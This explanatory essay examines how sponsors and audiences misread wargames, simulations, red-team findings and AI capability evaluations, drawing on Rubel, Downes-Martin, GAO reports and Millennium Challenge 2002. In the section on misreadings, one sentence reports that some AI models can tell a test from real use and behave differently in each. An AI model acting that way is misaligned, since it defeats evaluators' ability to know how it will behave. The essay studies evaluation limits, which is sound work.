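# How Sponsors and Audiences Misread Wargames, Simulations and Capability Evaluations

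## What wargames, simulations, red teams and capability evaluations produce

A wargame is a structured contest in which players make decisions for opposing sides and the consequences shape their next decisions. The modern form began in Prussia in the 1820s, when von Reiswitz and his son wrote rules for simulating tactical manoeuvres. The chief of the general staff introduced the rules to the army. Armed forces have used such games ever since to train officers and try out plans. Businesses, emergency services and humanitarian organisations use them too, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017). Governments and companies also run computer simulations, hire people to attack their own systems and, in recent years, test what AI models can do.

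Wargames, simulations, red teams and capability evaluations all produce a result under conditions that somebody chose. Sponsors, officials, journalists and the public may take that result for a forecast, a proof or permission to go ahead. A sponsor here is a person or body that commissions a game or test, pays for it or has a stake in its result.

### One island, four instruments

Suppose a defence ministry plans to hold an island against a landing from the sea. The plan relies on truck-mounted anti-ship missiles along the coast and a relief force that needs ten days to arrive.

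The ministry could have officers play the plan out. One team commands the defence and another, in a separate room, commands the invasion. After each turn, umpires decide the results of the moves. This step is called adjudication, and written rules or a computer model can replace the umpires. A game has free play if each side may choose its own moves and may win. An outcome is what happened in one particular run, such as the invasion fleet turning back on the sixth day. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* lists three essentials of any wargame: people who make decisions, friction that makes deciding hard, and consequences to which the players must respond.

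A simulation is a model, usually run on a computer, that calculates what follows from given inputs and rules, with or without human players. For the island, analysts might enter 100 missiles, a 40 per cent chance that each one sinks a ship, and a rule that the fleet withdraws once it has lost 30 ships. If the shots are independent, the fleet withdraws in more than 98 runs out of 100. If the chance of a sinking is 20 per cent instead, it withdraws in about one run out of 100. Both calculations are correct, but the island's fate depends on a hit rate and a withdrawal threshold that the analysts had to get from outside the simulation.

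People often confuse wargames with simulations. Appleget, Kline and Burks complain that too many in the US Department of Defense believe wargames are computer combat simulations for producing quantitative analyses. A wargame may use a simulation to determine the outcome of combat, but its purpose is to draw out human decisions. For the same reason, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games in which AI models play every side produce data about the models, not about people.

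A red team is a group assigned to play the adversary, attack a system or challenge a plan's assumptions. Given two weeks with the island plan, it might discover, without playing out a battle, that every missile battery receives its targets through a single radio relay. The term can be confusing because many militaries also use "red" for the opposing players inside a wargame. NATO Allied Command Transformation recommends naming player teams after the actors they represent.

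Suppose the missile crews now use an AI tool that proposes which ships to fire on, based on drone pictures. Before relying on it, the ministry orders a capability evaluation, a test of what an AI model can do under stated conditions. The tool identifies 184 ships correctly in 200 archived pictures, a score of 92 per cent. That score measures the model together with its harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. It also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the model's best performance through prompts, tools, training or computing time. A different harness might have produced 80 per cent or 97. The evaluation doesn't test whether tired crews would follow the tool's advice, or whether an enemy would paint its ships to look like ferries.

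The ministry has a wargame in which the fleet turned back, a percentage of simulated runs, a relay that the red team found vulnerable, and a score from a capability evaluation that used pictures. None of these is an estimate of the probability that the island would hold.

### What the game is for

Two wargames with the same map and forces can serve different purposes. A teaching game gives players experience of making decisions, while an analytical game gives other people information about decisions. Francis McHugh made this distinction in a 1966 US Naval War College text, which the UK Ministry of Defence quotes with approval. He advised designers to aim a game at one purpose or the other, even though most games do a little of both.

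Readers of a wargame's results need to know whether it was run for teaching or for analysis. In a teaching game about an island invasion, the umpires may revive a sunken landing force on the second day so that young officers can practise fighting on the beaches. This is good teaching, but it makes the game worthless as evidence of how often landing forces get ashore, because the umpires decided the outcome.

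Some analytical games are exploratory. They examine a new or poorly understood problem, and one or two runs may be enough to reveal a possibility nobody had considered. In the island case, for example, the invader might ignore the beaches and blockade the port. Other analytical games are meant to be played many times, so that designers can compare runs and test a hypothesis. To test whether batteries survive longer if they move every night, the designers would hold the forces and rules constant, have half the teams move their batteries and half keep them still, and bring in fresh players each time.

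The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, has run some wargames repeatedly. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Heginbotham, Cancian and Cancian, 2023) reports on 24 runs of a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and a later CSIS team ran a blockade game 26 times, according to CSIS's *Report Launch*. Repeating a game shows how much the outcome varies with the players and the dice, but it cannot expose an error that all the runs share, such as a wrong hit rate in the combat tables.

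### From outcome to decision

A finding is a claim about the world that someone draws from one or more outcomes. Findings lead to recommendations, which lead to decisions. At every step, someone has to add material that was not in the game.

"The batteries survived because the defender kept moving them" is still a statement about the run, whereas "Batteries that keep moving would survive a real bombardment" is a finding. To reach that finding, an analyst must first rule out other explanations, such as lucky dice or a generous rule for hiding trucks, and then bring evidence from outside the game, perhaps from field trials, that real crews can move as fast as the rules allowed. A recommendation to buy forty more launch vehicles also requires an aim, a price and a comparison with the alternatives, since sea mines might do the same job for less money. The minister who signs the order also judges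 how much risk the country should bear and is accountable for that judgement.

A published summary can move from outcomes to political inference to advice in a few lines. Heginbotham and colleagues report that in most scenarios the defenders beat the invasion but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. They then infer that the losses damaged the global position of the United States for many years, and three sentences later they recommend that the United States strengthen deterrence immediately. The recommendation may be right, but the 24 runs support the count of lost ships far more directly than the urgency of the advice. A reader who wants to contest that advice should look for the reasoning that connects it to the outcomes.

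Some wargame findings require little inference. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson ran a five-month British game of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected 42 vessels to carry the army across the Channel in seven days. In the game only 22 vessels were in operation by the tenth day, and the whole move took 34 days. Anyone could check the shortage of transports against the ships that existed, and planners later reworked the mobilisation and crossing plans. The UK Ministry of Defence also credits the game's consequences with part of Germany's failure in the first campaign of the First World War. That claim requires much more inference, because other people made nine years of decisions between the game and the war.

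### Valid knowledge and "valid-looking garbage"

*The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) examines the step from a game's outcome to a finding. Robert Rubel, then chairman of the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, counts knowledge as valid if it matches the real environment well enough to help solve a problem. Games can produce such knowledge, but they can also produce what he calls "valid-looking garbage", and he thinks wargaming has no accepted criteria for telling the two apart.

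Rubel borrows a scale of uncertainty from John Hanley, who wrote a dissertation on wargaming. The scale begins with engineering problems, in which every element is known. Next come problems where we know only the odds of the starting position (where a submarine might be), problems where chance affects the result of an action (whether a missile hits), and problems where an opponent chooses freely. The last category is problems we understand too poorly to describe in those terms. War mostly belongs in this category, and games suit it because they are loosely structured too. Because of that loose structure, Rubel calls their results "indicative", meaning that at best they point to possibilities and to likely links between cause and effect. No game can truly predict, because a commander who has learned the right lesson can still lose through bad luck.

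An indicative result is useful only if the causes at work in the game resemble causes in the world. Rubel calls a defect that breaks this resemblance a "game artifact". For example, an umpire might read from the wrong weapons table, or a screen might show an enemy unit far from its true position, so that the defender reacts to a threat that isn't there. Players also produce artifacts. Some lose interest after the umpires forbid them a reasonable move. Many are bolder than they would be in reality, because nobody dies and nothing follows the last turn. If the island's attacker uses up his whole fleet on the final day, he may be reckless because the game is about to end.

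Dice can also give a wargame a very unlikely result. In a board game at the college, a small force heavily damaged a larger fleet through a string of lucky rolls. It scored a hit only by rolling a one or a two on a ten-sided die, and the chance of five such rolls in a row is 0.2^5, or about three in ten thousand. Running a simulation thousands of times would show how rare that result is. Most wargames are played only once, so an unlikely result may be the only one on record. Rubel also doubts that a streak of lucky rolls can represent everything the designers left out of the model. He thinks real circumstances would line up that way even more rarely, though he offers no data for this.

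Much depends on how a game is adjudicated. Rubel accepts that an analyst can reason backwards from the outcome to its causes if fixed rules settle every clash and represent combat well. Umpires who judge freely sometimes start with the situation the sponsor needs for the next turn and work out what must have happened to bring it about. A game run this way can still reveal a flaw in a plan, but it cannot show who would win.

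Rubel's most telling case is a Naval War College game of 2000, in which the players on the American side had to act very quickly at the brink of war to avoid catastrophic losses. A small cell of experts stood in for the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed it to decide fast. It did, and the players struck first and won a smashing victory. Afterwards, computer networks that speed up command were judged to be very valuable. Rubel, who watched the game, thinks the unrealistic leadership cell invalidated that judgement, because the players could act fast only with quick political approval, which the directors had pressed the cell to give. This is one observer's view, but he gives a specific reason that others who were present could confirm or dispute.

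As a remedy, he suggests treating a game as artificial military history. The analyst establishes what happened, traces each effect to the player decisions and umpire rulings that produced it, and then evaluates the means the players used. Some results need less scrutiny because they would be true whoever won. In one homeland security game, for example, a state emergency agency learned that the rules required it to request federal help formally rather than expect it to arrive automatically.

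### What players learn that readers do not

Many commanders prefer wargames to written studies, even though the results need careful handling. *Why Wargaming Works* (Perla and McGrady, 2011) argues that this is because a game gives its players "synthetic experience", which is closer to having lived through an event than to having read about it.

The argument draws on the psychology of fiction. Readers briefly believe a story, then more slowly sort out what is real, and they do this less well when they have no need to act on the story. A player, though, must act within it, explain the choice to colleagues and live with the consequences. Players also construct the part of the narrative that the designers don't supply, so they come to see it as their own. If relief reaches the island on the tenth day, an officer who has lost half her batteries by the fourth and must choose which town to leave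 uncovered will understand that delay better than someone who reads about it in a staff paper.

The evidence for this claim is limited. Perla and McGrady cite an experiment in which students took longer to confirm that George Washington was the first US president after reading a suspenseful account of his election, but concede that it "doesn't prove much". They do not compare officers who played a game with officers who read the report on it. Admiral Nimitz provided better support in 1950, when he said that the navy's prewar games had left nothing in the Pacific a surprise except the kamikaze attacks. However, he was a victorious admiral addressing the college that ran the games, so he was likely to praise them. Perla and McGrady also mention a counterexample, a July 2004 game that did not seem to help the US Federal Emergency Management Agency respond to Hurricane Katrina.

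Perla and McGrady also acknowledge that a game can convince its players just as well when its premises are false, so the players' conviction is not evidence that the premises were right. In Dark Winter, a smallpox game of June 2001, former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and the designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten more. Nunn later told Congress that the players had been desperate and the country was unprepared. Perla and McGrady think the infection rate was far too high and the catastrophe therefore overstated. They also describe a fault that is harder to spot, the "sanitary fantasy", in which a game leaves out whatever its designers would rather not imagine, such as the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in a game about Iraq.

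### Five misreadings

The simplest mistake is to read an *outcome as a forecast*. For example, a fleet turns back in a game, and an official tells a newspaper that an invasion would fail. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that a wargame can illustrate that something is plausible but cannot establish that it is probable. The official could correctly say that the fleet turned back once, under those rules and with those players.

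Validation means showing that a model or concept agrees with the real world well enough for a stated use. Someone who takes an *outcome as validation* claims that the game has proved the concept of mobile batteries. This kind of claim became notorious after the US exercise Millennium Challenge 2002. NATO Allied Command Transformation holds that wargames are not validation tools by themselves, though they can form part of a validation process. Validation also applies only to the stated use, so trials at sea might validate the island simulation for counting ships lost to missiles while its rule for when the fleet gives up remains a pure guess.

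People treat an *outcome as a licence for action* when they base a decision solely on a result that supports at most part of the case. The minister does this by sending the relief force home because "we won without it". Someone can interpret the game correctly and still make this error. Even if mobile batteries would stop a landing, the decision also depends on allies, money, the chance of a blockade instead and the consequences of being wrong.

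The *absence of a problem taken as proof of safety* occurs mostly with red teams and capability evaluations. A red team attacks the island's command network for two weeks and finds no way in, so the ministry declares the network secure. The AI tool never proposes firing on a ferry during its test, so the crews get it the next month. In both cases, the testers learned only that they found no fault in the time they had, using their own skills and methods. Evaluations of AI models before deployment also do not always predict real-world behaviour, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of an international assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The press release for that assessment, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, adds that some models can distinguish a test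 from real use and behave differently in each.

The last misreading is the opposite mistake, the *dismissal of an unwelcome result because "it was only a game"*. A sponsor can cite the artifacts and lucky dice described above to support it, but a fair dismissal identifies the defect and shows that it produced the result. Rubel finds both a fair and an unfair dismissal in a game the Japanese played before the Battle of Midway in 1942. The umpires put a sunken Japanese carrier back into play, and historians have mocked them for it. Rubel defends them because the sinking came from a wildly improbable roll for a type of bomber that rarely hit ships. But someone also asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the fleet while it was raiding Midway, and the planners seem to have ignored the question, although they had found no fault in that part of the game. Their plan relied on surprise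 and they had no time to write another, but they did not even order wider searches in the sector from which an ambush could come.

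## Commissioning a game: what the sponsor wants and what a game can answer

The Midway planners ignored a question that came up in their own game. From this, Rubel (2019) concludes in *Wargaming for Innovation* that organisations must be ready for unwelcome findings from a game. Whether they are ready depends partly on choices the sponsor makes months before anyone plays. The sponsor decides what to ask, whether to use a game at all, who designs it, who may change the design, who analyses the play and what result would count against the plan. Sponsors can fix the answer in advance through any of these choices, even without noticing.

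### The question

Stephen Downes-Martin, a professor at the US Naval War College, thinks sponsors too often come to the first meeting wanting help with a half-worked solution to a problem nobody has stated, or wanting to promote an answer they already hold. In *Your boss, players and sponsor* (2012), he recommends interviewing the sponsor in person for about an hour, with the interview built around four questions in a set order.

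The game director first asks the sponsor "what do you want?" and does not argue with the answer. The director then asks "why do you want it?" and repeats the question after each answer until the sponsor's real priorities emerge. Asking "why don't you have it?" reveals earlier attempts and the institutional pressures that made them fail. Finally, the director asks "when are you rotating out of here?", because most senior US officers change posts every year or two and a result that arrives after the sponsor leaves is likely to have no effect. The director then writes one to three pages for the sponsor to correct or sign.

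Suppose a general asks for a game about mobile missile batteries on an island. When the designer asks why, he says the island must hold for ten days, because the relief force can't arrive sooner. The game is now about holding the island until relief arrives, so sea mines or a faster relief force belong in it as much as the batteries do. The designer has to put these questions to the general himself. Downes-Martin once refused to proceed on the word of a sponsor's staff, and when he finally met the sponsor, the sponsor flatly contradicted them about his main objective.

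A game's purpose can be modest. *Sponsoring a Wargame*, a guide from CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, gives sponsors a choice between introducing a concept to players, exploring an idea and refining a concept through repeated games. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), the report of a working group of 17 wargamers, warns that a vaguer purpose can hide an intended outcome. A sponsor who asks designers to "demonstrate" or "validate" the batteries has probably already made up their mind about them.

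### Whether a game suits the question

Elizabeth Bartels, a RAND analyst, advises sponsors in *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (War on the Rocks, 2016) that a wargame is not the best approach if they want a number. A general who needs to know how often a missile hits should use field trials or a simulation. Games work best for studying human decisions in conflict, and early on, while people still disagree about what the problem is. If the general has already signed the contract for the launchers, a game can only give him quotations to support the purchase.

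Officials across the US Department of Defense were just as cautious. They told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that nobody should use a single wargame to justify a major decision, and that games cannot show leaders which weapons to buy or how many (GAO, *Defense Analysis*, 2023). The Joint Chiefs of Staff go further in their planning guidance, claiming that wargames and experiments "provide evidentiary basis for investment decisions", though they mean the combined results of several.

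Sometimes a sponsor only needs a discussion, which is cheaper and quicker than a wargame, but calling that discussion a wargame is misleading. Rubel describes this practice in an essay appended to Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004), *Wargame Pathologies*, a joint study by CNA and the Naval War College. Wargamers call such an event a BOGSAT, for "bunch of guys sitting around a table". Rubel's test is whether the report covers plans, battles and decisions or only what participants said. He blames either poorly defined objectives or a sponsor who wants to control the output. A controlling sponsor has the planning and evaluation done beforehand, then invites hand-picked people to discuss the results. If the sponsor's report then says "the game demonstrated" something, the claim is unsupported because the participants didn't play anything out.

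### Who designs the game

A US military sponsor can use an in-house team, a federally funded research centre or a commercial contractor. US Strategic Command told GAO that it relies on government staff for nearly all its games, while Indo-Pacific Command relies almost entirely on outsiders. Sponsors often use outsiders because in-house capacity is short. The Naval War College can meet about 40 per cent of the demand for its games, and eight of the 11 combatant commands said they lacked the resources they needed. Outsiders may also know more about space systems or a particular adversary. In-house teams can get classified data more easily and can order officers to take part. One official recalled a research centre that knew too little about certain underwater capabilities to adjudicate the players' moves.

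Every provider faces some pressure. Research centres may refuse work if the sponsor compromises their objectivity, and Naval War College staff work outside their sponsors' chain of command, but other in-house teams may answer to the people whose plan they are testing. Contractors have a financial reason to please the client, much as AI developers have a commercial interest in the tests they run on their own models. Officials at one combatant command told GAO that a game run by an aerospace company left them wondering whether the company was using it to recommend systems it also sold. A contractor's analyst who hopes for more work may tilt a result without cheating or being asked to, by choosing the more favourable of two defensible wordings.

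A game's designer can make many mistakes. Weuve and colleagues divide a wargame into ten elements and list the ways each can fail. The table gives one failure for each element, with an invented example from the island game.

| Element | Failure | In the island game |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Someone has fixed the outcome, so playing to win breaks the game | Umpires have orders to keep the batteries alive until day ten |
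| Scenario | Realistic options are missing for no good reason | The invader may land but may not blockade |
| Database | The data are wrong or incomplete | Missile stocks are five years out of date |
| Models | A model does a job it was not built for | A rough supply model settles the missile exchange |
| Rules and procedures | The rules do not cover a situation that arises | Nobody knows what happens to a captured battery |
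| Infrastructure | Stand-in equipment differs from the real thing | An office network replaces a jammed radio link |
| Participants | Players are unqualified for their roles | A lieutenant plays the prime minister |
| Analysis | "Declaring victory" replaces analysis | The report says the game validated the concept |
| Culture and environment | Players will not break with their service's norms | Naval officers refuse to give up a ship |
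| Audience | Players hold back because of who will read the report | Nobody mentions an ally's slow reply |

The participants started the list with failures they remembered from their own games, then organised it using a framework from Perla's earlier book. They say the approach is not strictly scientific. A sponsor can use the list to see where to look for faults, but not to estimate how common each one is.

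Weuve and colleagues call a game healthy if it meets its objectives, and they accept that winning support for a doctrine can be a realistic objective. This definition needs care because a game that won support for a bad doctrine would count as healthy, although they do warn that healthy games can have harmful side effects.

A sponsor's expectations often enter through the scenario. A general who believes in mobile batteries naturally pictures a beach landing, because he bought them for that kind of war. Even if everyone plays honestly, a game about a landing will reveal nothing about a blockade. The 2017 working group lists the choice of scenarios to support traditional procurement as one of the obstacles to good games.

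Assumptions that the sponsor won't allow anyone to question work in a similar way. Every game needs some fixed assumptions, since designers can't reopen every question at once. A game about how missile crews move at night can reasonably take allied support for granted, but in a game about whether the island can hold, the same assumption may settle the answer. A fixed assumption is a warning sign if dropping it would endanger the conclusion the sponsor wants.

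### Who may overrule the design

Downes-Martin's main argument is that the director's boss, the senior players and the sponsor can all damage a game. They usually lack expertise in game design and may have a stake in the result. He adds that leaders lose specialist skills and overestimate their control over events, but his support for this is thin: a chapter in a book by Garry Wills and a magazine article by Malcolm Gladwell.

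His argument about conflicts of interest is stronger. He takes it from David Goodstein, a former vice-provost of Caltech, who identified three conditions present in nearly all cases of scientific fraud. The culprits thought they already knew the answer, they were under career pressure, and they worked in a field where nobody expects experiments to reproduce exactly. All three can easily apply to the sponsor of an important wargame. But plenty of honest people work under the same conditions, so finding them justifies inspecting a game but doesn't prove that anyone rigged it.

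Senior players can do harm even when they mean well. Downes-Martin watched a retired three-star officer redesign a game during play and seriously damage the results for the serving four-star officer who had sponsored it. The director lacked the skill and nerve to stop him. Changes made during play are dangerous because nobody has time to work out what else they will affect.

He advises directors to recruit senior players early instead of just inviting them. The director explains the objectives, adopts any good ideas while the design can still change, and turns down anyone who won't play the game as designed. If a senior player rebels anyway, the director should halt play, warn the sponsor and his own superiors of the likely damage, and record the changes. He must still make the changes if his superiors order them. This may not save the game, but it gives readers of the report evidence of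 what changed.

Changing a game during play can be justified. Bartels points out that sticking rigidly to a design can slow play, make participants unhappy and produce less useful data. She asks designers to explain each change to the players and say how it affects the findings, because unexplained changes destroy trust, as they did when the directors of Millennium Challenge 2002 overruled the red force. Readers should be suspicious if every change favoured the sponsor's side, or if nobody kept a record of the changes.

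Deadlines also override a game's design. Rubel writes that Defense Department games last a set number of days, whether or not the players have finished. When time runs short, the director usually skips ahead to the phase the sponsor wants to see. If the island game jumps from the fourth day to the ninth, the umpires must invent five days of decisions and their results, including how many batteries survived. Rubel would rather let some games stop unfinished and have a later game continue them.

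### Who analyses the play

Analysts from the design team know the game well and can question the players at once, which matters because, by Downes-Martin's rough estimate, 90 per cent of the data is in the players' heads and is lost unless somebody records it immediately. Outside analysts, however, are freer to deliver bad news. The 2017 working group wants an independent review board with the authority to examine everything from the objectives to the analysis. It expects the objection that such safeguards are slow and expensive, and replies that the time and money have to be weighed against the importance of the game. Rubel went further and proposed a wargaming inspector general, whom Congress should appoint if the Defense Department could not.

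A sponsor's impatience can undo the work of either kind of analyst. Weuve and colleagues describe sponsors who ask for a "quick look" after the game and never look at the results again. According to the working group, senior people rarely read the full report and prefer the briefing given straight after play, before anyone has traced the outcomes to their causes. The group also describes reports that credit players with findings that did not come from their play. A reader can check for this by picking a finding and asking which move led to it. A sponsor sitting on the only analysis team is a more obvious warning sign.

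### What would change the sponsor's mind

Before play begins, the general could write down which results would make him hesitate. He might write, "If the invaders hold the port on day ten in most of our games, I will delay the launcher order until we have compared it with mines." If he can't think of any result that would affect the order, he doesn't need a game to decide it. An exploratory game is harder to plan for because its value lies in surprises, but he can still list which of his beliefs are open to challenge.

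Sponsors have reason to avoid such a commitment, because it makes a loss embarrassing. The working group observes that military organisations resist games in which Blue, their own side, can fail. Bartels tells sponsors to welcome a Blue loss as a sign of a fair game. That goes slightly too far. A fair game must make it possible for Blue to lose, but Blue can also lose its fleet because the game uses a wrong hit rate.

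The working group advises directors to keep the game as consistent as possible with the sponsor's preconceptions, so that he will accept the results, but never to let those preconceptions drive the design or the analysis. It is hard to do both. One member, Gil Cardona, treats the sponsor as the main judge of validity. He says a game should count as valid if the sponsor leaves feeling "fed" and his objectives are met, but a game that flatters the sponsor could easily pass that test. Downes-Martin's definition in the same report is safer because outsiders can check its criteria, which are whether the objectives suited a game, whether the design fitted them and whether the players followed the design.

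### Poor games and games made to deceive

A game made incompetently can mislead a sponsor as badly as one made to deceive, but the two problems need different remedies. Better training and careful playtesting help with incompetence but do little against someone who knows how to make a rigged game look sound.

Downes-Martin and colleagues call such games "malign". They argue that the opposite of a valid, useful wargame is one that appears valid and leads an intelligent decision maker into error. Half the working group imagined how to build one. They suggested leaving electronic warfare out of a game about missiles, putting advocates of a concept on the adjudication team, letting the sponsor lead Blue and keeping the real decision maker away until the final briefing. They then proposed 29 countermeasures, including independent monitors and an outside archive that logs every change to the data.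 The exercise shows how deception could work, but it was a structured discussion and not a survey of games, so it can't be used to estimate how often deception happens.

Outsiders may also be unable to tell deception from carelessness. The group says that, at best, deception comes from people who sincerely believe they are right and want to keep contrary evidence out.

Rubel describes a serious error that nobody intended. In a large game for students from several war colleges, Blue's air commanders kept complaining about their results. The staff investigated and found that the computer simulation treated Blue's tactical aircraft as only 25 per cent effective at night. The rule predated the use of night-vision goggles and infrared imaging. The staff found the error because it hurt Blue's results. If it had doubled Blue's effectiveness, the same commanders might not have complained, and the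 staff might have had no reason to investigate. Sponsors and players who check only disappointing results will leave errors in their favour uncorrected, even if they are honest.

### How much evidence there is

There is little direct evidence that sponsorship shifts wargame results. GAO reports what officials believe and remember, including the case of the aerospace company, but it did not measure bias. Weuve and colleagues rely on professional experience, and Downes-Martin describes a few incidents he witnessed. None of these sources compares games on the same question with and without a sponsor's involvement. A useful test would be to give several teams the island problem, tell only some of them that their client wants to buy launchers, and have analysts compare the designs and findings without knowing which teams were told.

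The Defense Department's own records can't easily fill the gap. The department created a central repository of wargames after 2015, but most organisations don't have to contribute, and several officials GAO interviewed did not know it existed. Five years after Pentagon leaders set out to revive wargaming, *When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, concluded that nobody yet knew whether the department's games were working.

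GAO made ten recommendations in 2023, and the department agreed with all of them. GAO has since closed three, after the Navy, Air Force and Space Force set education or qualification standards for their wargamers. These standards may lead to fewer design mistakes, but they don't change who pays the designers. The other seven recommendations remain open, including the one closest to the problem of sponsorship, an assessment of the risks of using internal and external providers. The department said the National Defense University would carry out the assessment but had given GAO no update as of December 2025.

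### The sponsors' reply

Sponsors can fairly answer that they know which decision is coming, when it is due and what the decision maker needs to learn. Without sponsors, designers may produce an excellent game about a question nobody faces. The working group largely agrees. It wants the sponsor involved from design to final report, the game to address a major concern of the decision maker, and the results to arrive in time to use. The claim that people seldom use a game nobody asked for also rests on experience rather than figures, but it is plausible, because no one is waiting for the report.

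The Navy's logistics game of May 2022 shows that a sponsor can set the question without controlling the whole process. The Navy's deputy chief for logistics sponsored the game, and the Naval War College ran it with more than 200 participants. It was the second of three games, and its designers drew on the first and on two related games by the Center for Naval Analyses. The Navy concluded that the most useful investments gave commanders flexibility, and that many of them were relatively cheap. It planned to use the results in its logistics concepts and spending decisions.

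The working group also suggests that sponsors who take part should play Red, and never Blue or umpire. The general would then spend the game looking for ways to take the island he defends. He could still go easy on the defenders, so an independent monitor should watch his team as well.

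## Millennium Challenge 2002: from a constrained exercise to "validated" concepts

US Joint Forces Command tested its own ideas about future war in Millennium Challenge 2002, a game that its staff designed and ran from 24 July to 15 August. The game cost $250 million and linked 42 computer models into a single system. About 13,500 people took part, at nine sites with live forces and 17 with simulated ones. Major General Dean Cash told reporters that September that his directorate had developed the concepts and his office had also designed the experiment (Department of Defense, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002).

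The main concept, rapid decisive operations, meant ending a war quickly by weakening the enemy leaders' will and ability to resist instead of wearing down their forces. Three other concepts supported it. A standing joint force headquarters was a permanent team of 50 to 60 specialists from all the services that could form the core of a wartime headquarters. Operational net assessment was a shared body of analysis that treated the enemy as a system and linked possible American actions to their likely effects. Effects-based operations meant choosing military, diplomatic and economic actions to produce those effects.

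In *Millennium Challenge 2002*, Myers (2002), an analyst at the command, gives the hypothesis that linked these concepts. If a headquarters of this kind had such an assessment and used effects-based operations, American forces in 2007 could conduct rapid decisive operations "against a determined 2007 enemy". Testing that hypothesis required an enemy who was free to resist.

### A free fight on a fixed timetable

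Just before the exercise, General Kernan, who led the command, called it free play and said of the opposition force, "The OPFOR has the ability to win here." Zenko (2015) quotes him in *Millennium Challenge*, an account based on interviews with most of the senior officers involved. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell commanded a Blue team of 350. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general whom Kernan had chosen for his deviousness, commanded a Red team of 90. A control group led by Gary Luck, a retired general, umpired.

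Congress had also ordered the command to include live forces. Because of the war in Afghanistan, the services could lend their C-17 transport aircraft for only 36 hours, and real paratroopers and marines had to carry out their assault in that window, whatever happened in the simulated war. A Red team that is free to win may delay a landing for weeks or make it impossible, so the command could not both keep its promise to Van Riper and hold the live assault on schedule unless Red's moves happened to allow the landing in time.

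The command's analysis plan was also weak because it defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the main concept. This definition did not include rejecting the concept, although Cash told reporters that he worked hard to make concepts fail.

### The opening attack

Van Riper put his objections in writing on 12 August, three days before the exercise ended. The Defense Department released a partly censored copy of his report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, in 2024, eleven years after a researcher requested it, according to the National Security Archive (2024).

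In the scenario, Van Riper played a rogue general who controlled the south of a country on the Gulf. Blue gave him until the morning of 27 July to meet a list of demands. He tried twice to open talks and failed. On 26 July he rehearsed an attack by flying about two-thirds of the aircraft he meant to use, keeping them over land, and Blue did not react. Early the next morning he watched a second group of American amphibious ships come through the straits. He concluded that Blue would attack whatever he did, so he struck first.

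Van Riper's forces fired missiles from the shore, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, while boats loaded with explosives rushed the fleet. Zenko puts the losses at 19 American ships, including the aircraft carrier. Van Riper told him the attack was over in five or ten minutes.

Van Riper reports that a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare assessed the damage from the missile hits and counted major warships and amphibious ships among the ships destroyed. The control group ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper's table shows that the control group listed many ships as fully operational that the officer had judged out of action. According to Van Riper, the group based its numbers on the "minimal ships needed" for Blue to continue.

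Kernan later told Zenko that he didn't have much choice. Troops were waiting for orders at Fort Bragg, at Fort Irwin and off San Diego, and he had to carry out the landings.

### Taking control of Red

Some of the limits on Red were in place before the attack. The control group let Blue's ships and advance forces move into the Gulf unhindered before play began, and refused to allow the mines and missile attacks that Red had planned for that period. Red could not start a significant offensive between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. because the command lacked the staff to run the game around the clock. Red also had to justify each of its weapons in detail, but Blue fired 67 more missile interceptors than the Navy could have owned in 2007, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early. Van Riper advised readers to draw no conclusions from Blue's success in missile defence.

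The limits became much tighter on 29 July, when the exercise director began sending orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. The director did this because Blue had not yet "set conditions" for the landings, meaning that Red's defences were still too strong. Control staff told Red's air-defence batteries to switch on their radars and absorb the strikes this would attract. The staff would then turn off, in the model, any batteries that survived the strikes. Zenko adds that they forbade Red to fire on Blue's transport aircraft.

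On the same day, Van Riper announced that he would use sarin, a nerve agent, if Blue invaded the mainland. The director refused to allow it, saying it did not fit the character Van Riper was playing. Van Riper disagreed, because the character sketch he had been using included a readiness to use chemical weapons in exactly that case. He stepped down as commander and stayed on as an adviser.

Control staff scripted more and more of the fighting after that. On 5 August Blue's planners found they could not assemble enough force to take four disputed islands, so control staff had the Red troops on two of them surrender. Blue's sensors also failed to find the Red commander. Control staff then scripted his location every day until 9 August, when Blue's special forces killed him at the scheduled time.

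Van Riper concluded that the result had been "preordained from at least 31 July" and that the command could present the event only as training. But Zenko describes him as a prominent sceptic of the concepts who set out to expose their shortcomings. He also couldn't see Blue's side of the game, and control staff told him afterwards that many of Blue's information operations had never reached him. Still, he rated the effect of each constraint separately and dismissed several as minor, including news broadcasts that favoured Blue.

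The command came to agree with him on the main point. In its final report, which Zenko quotes, it conceded that Red's "free-play was eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted" and that the scripting ensured a Blue victory. The public could not read the 752-page report for years.

### What the command could fairly defend

Kernan's best argument was that putting the ships back was normal. Thousands of troops had travelled to take part, and ending the exercise on its fourth day would have wasted their training and most of the experiment. The reporter who raised the sinking at the September briefing conceded that he had heard the same about other wargames. A staff that loses its fleet early in an exercise can still learn how to plan an airborne landing later in it.

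Some of the restrictions also made sense. If Red had contaminated the landing zone with a persistent chemical, Kernan said, a real commander would have waited or landed elsewhere. The command could do neither, because it had the aircraft for only 36 hours and could land only in certain training areas. Forbidding the chemicals kept these practical limits from deciding the simulated war in the Gulf.

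At another point, control staff made Blue launch a hasty raid in worse conditions than its commander would have accepted. They wanted to see how fast his headquarters could turn new intelligence into a plan, and the raid's success mattered little for that purpose.

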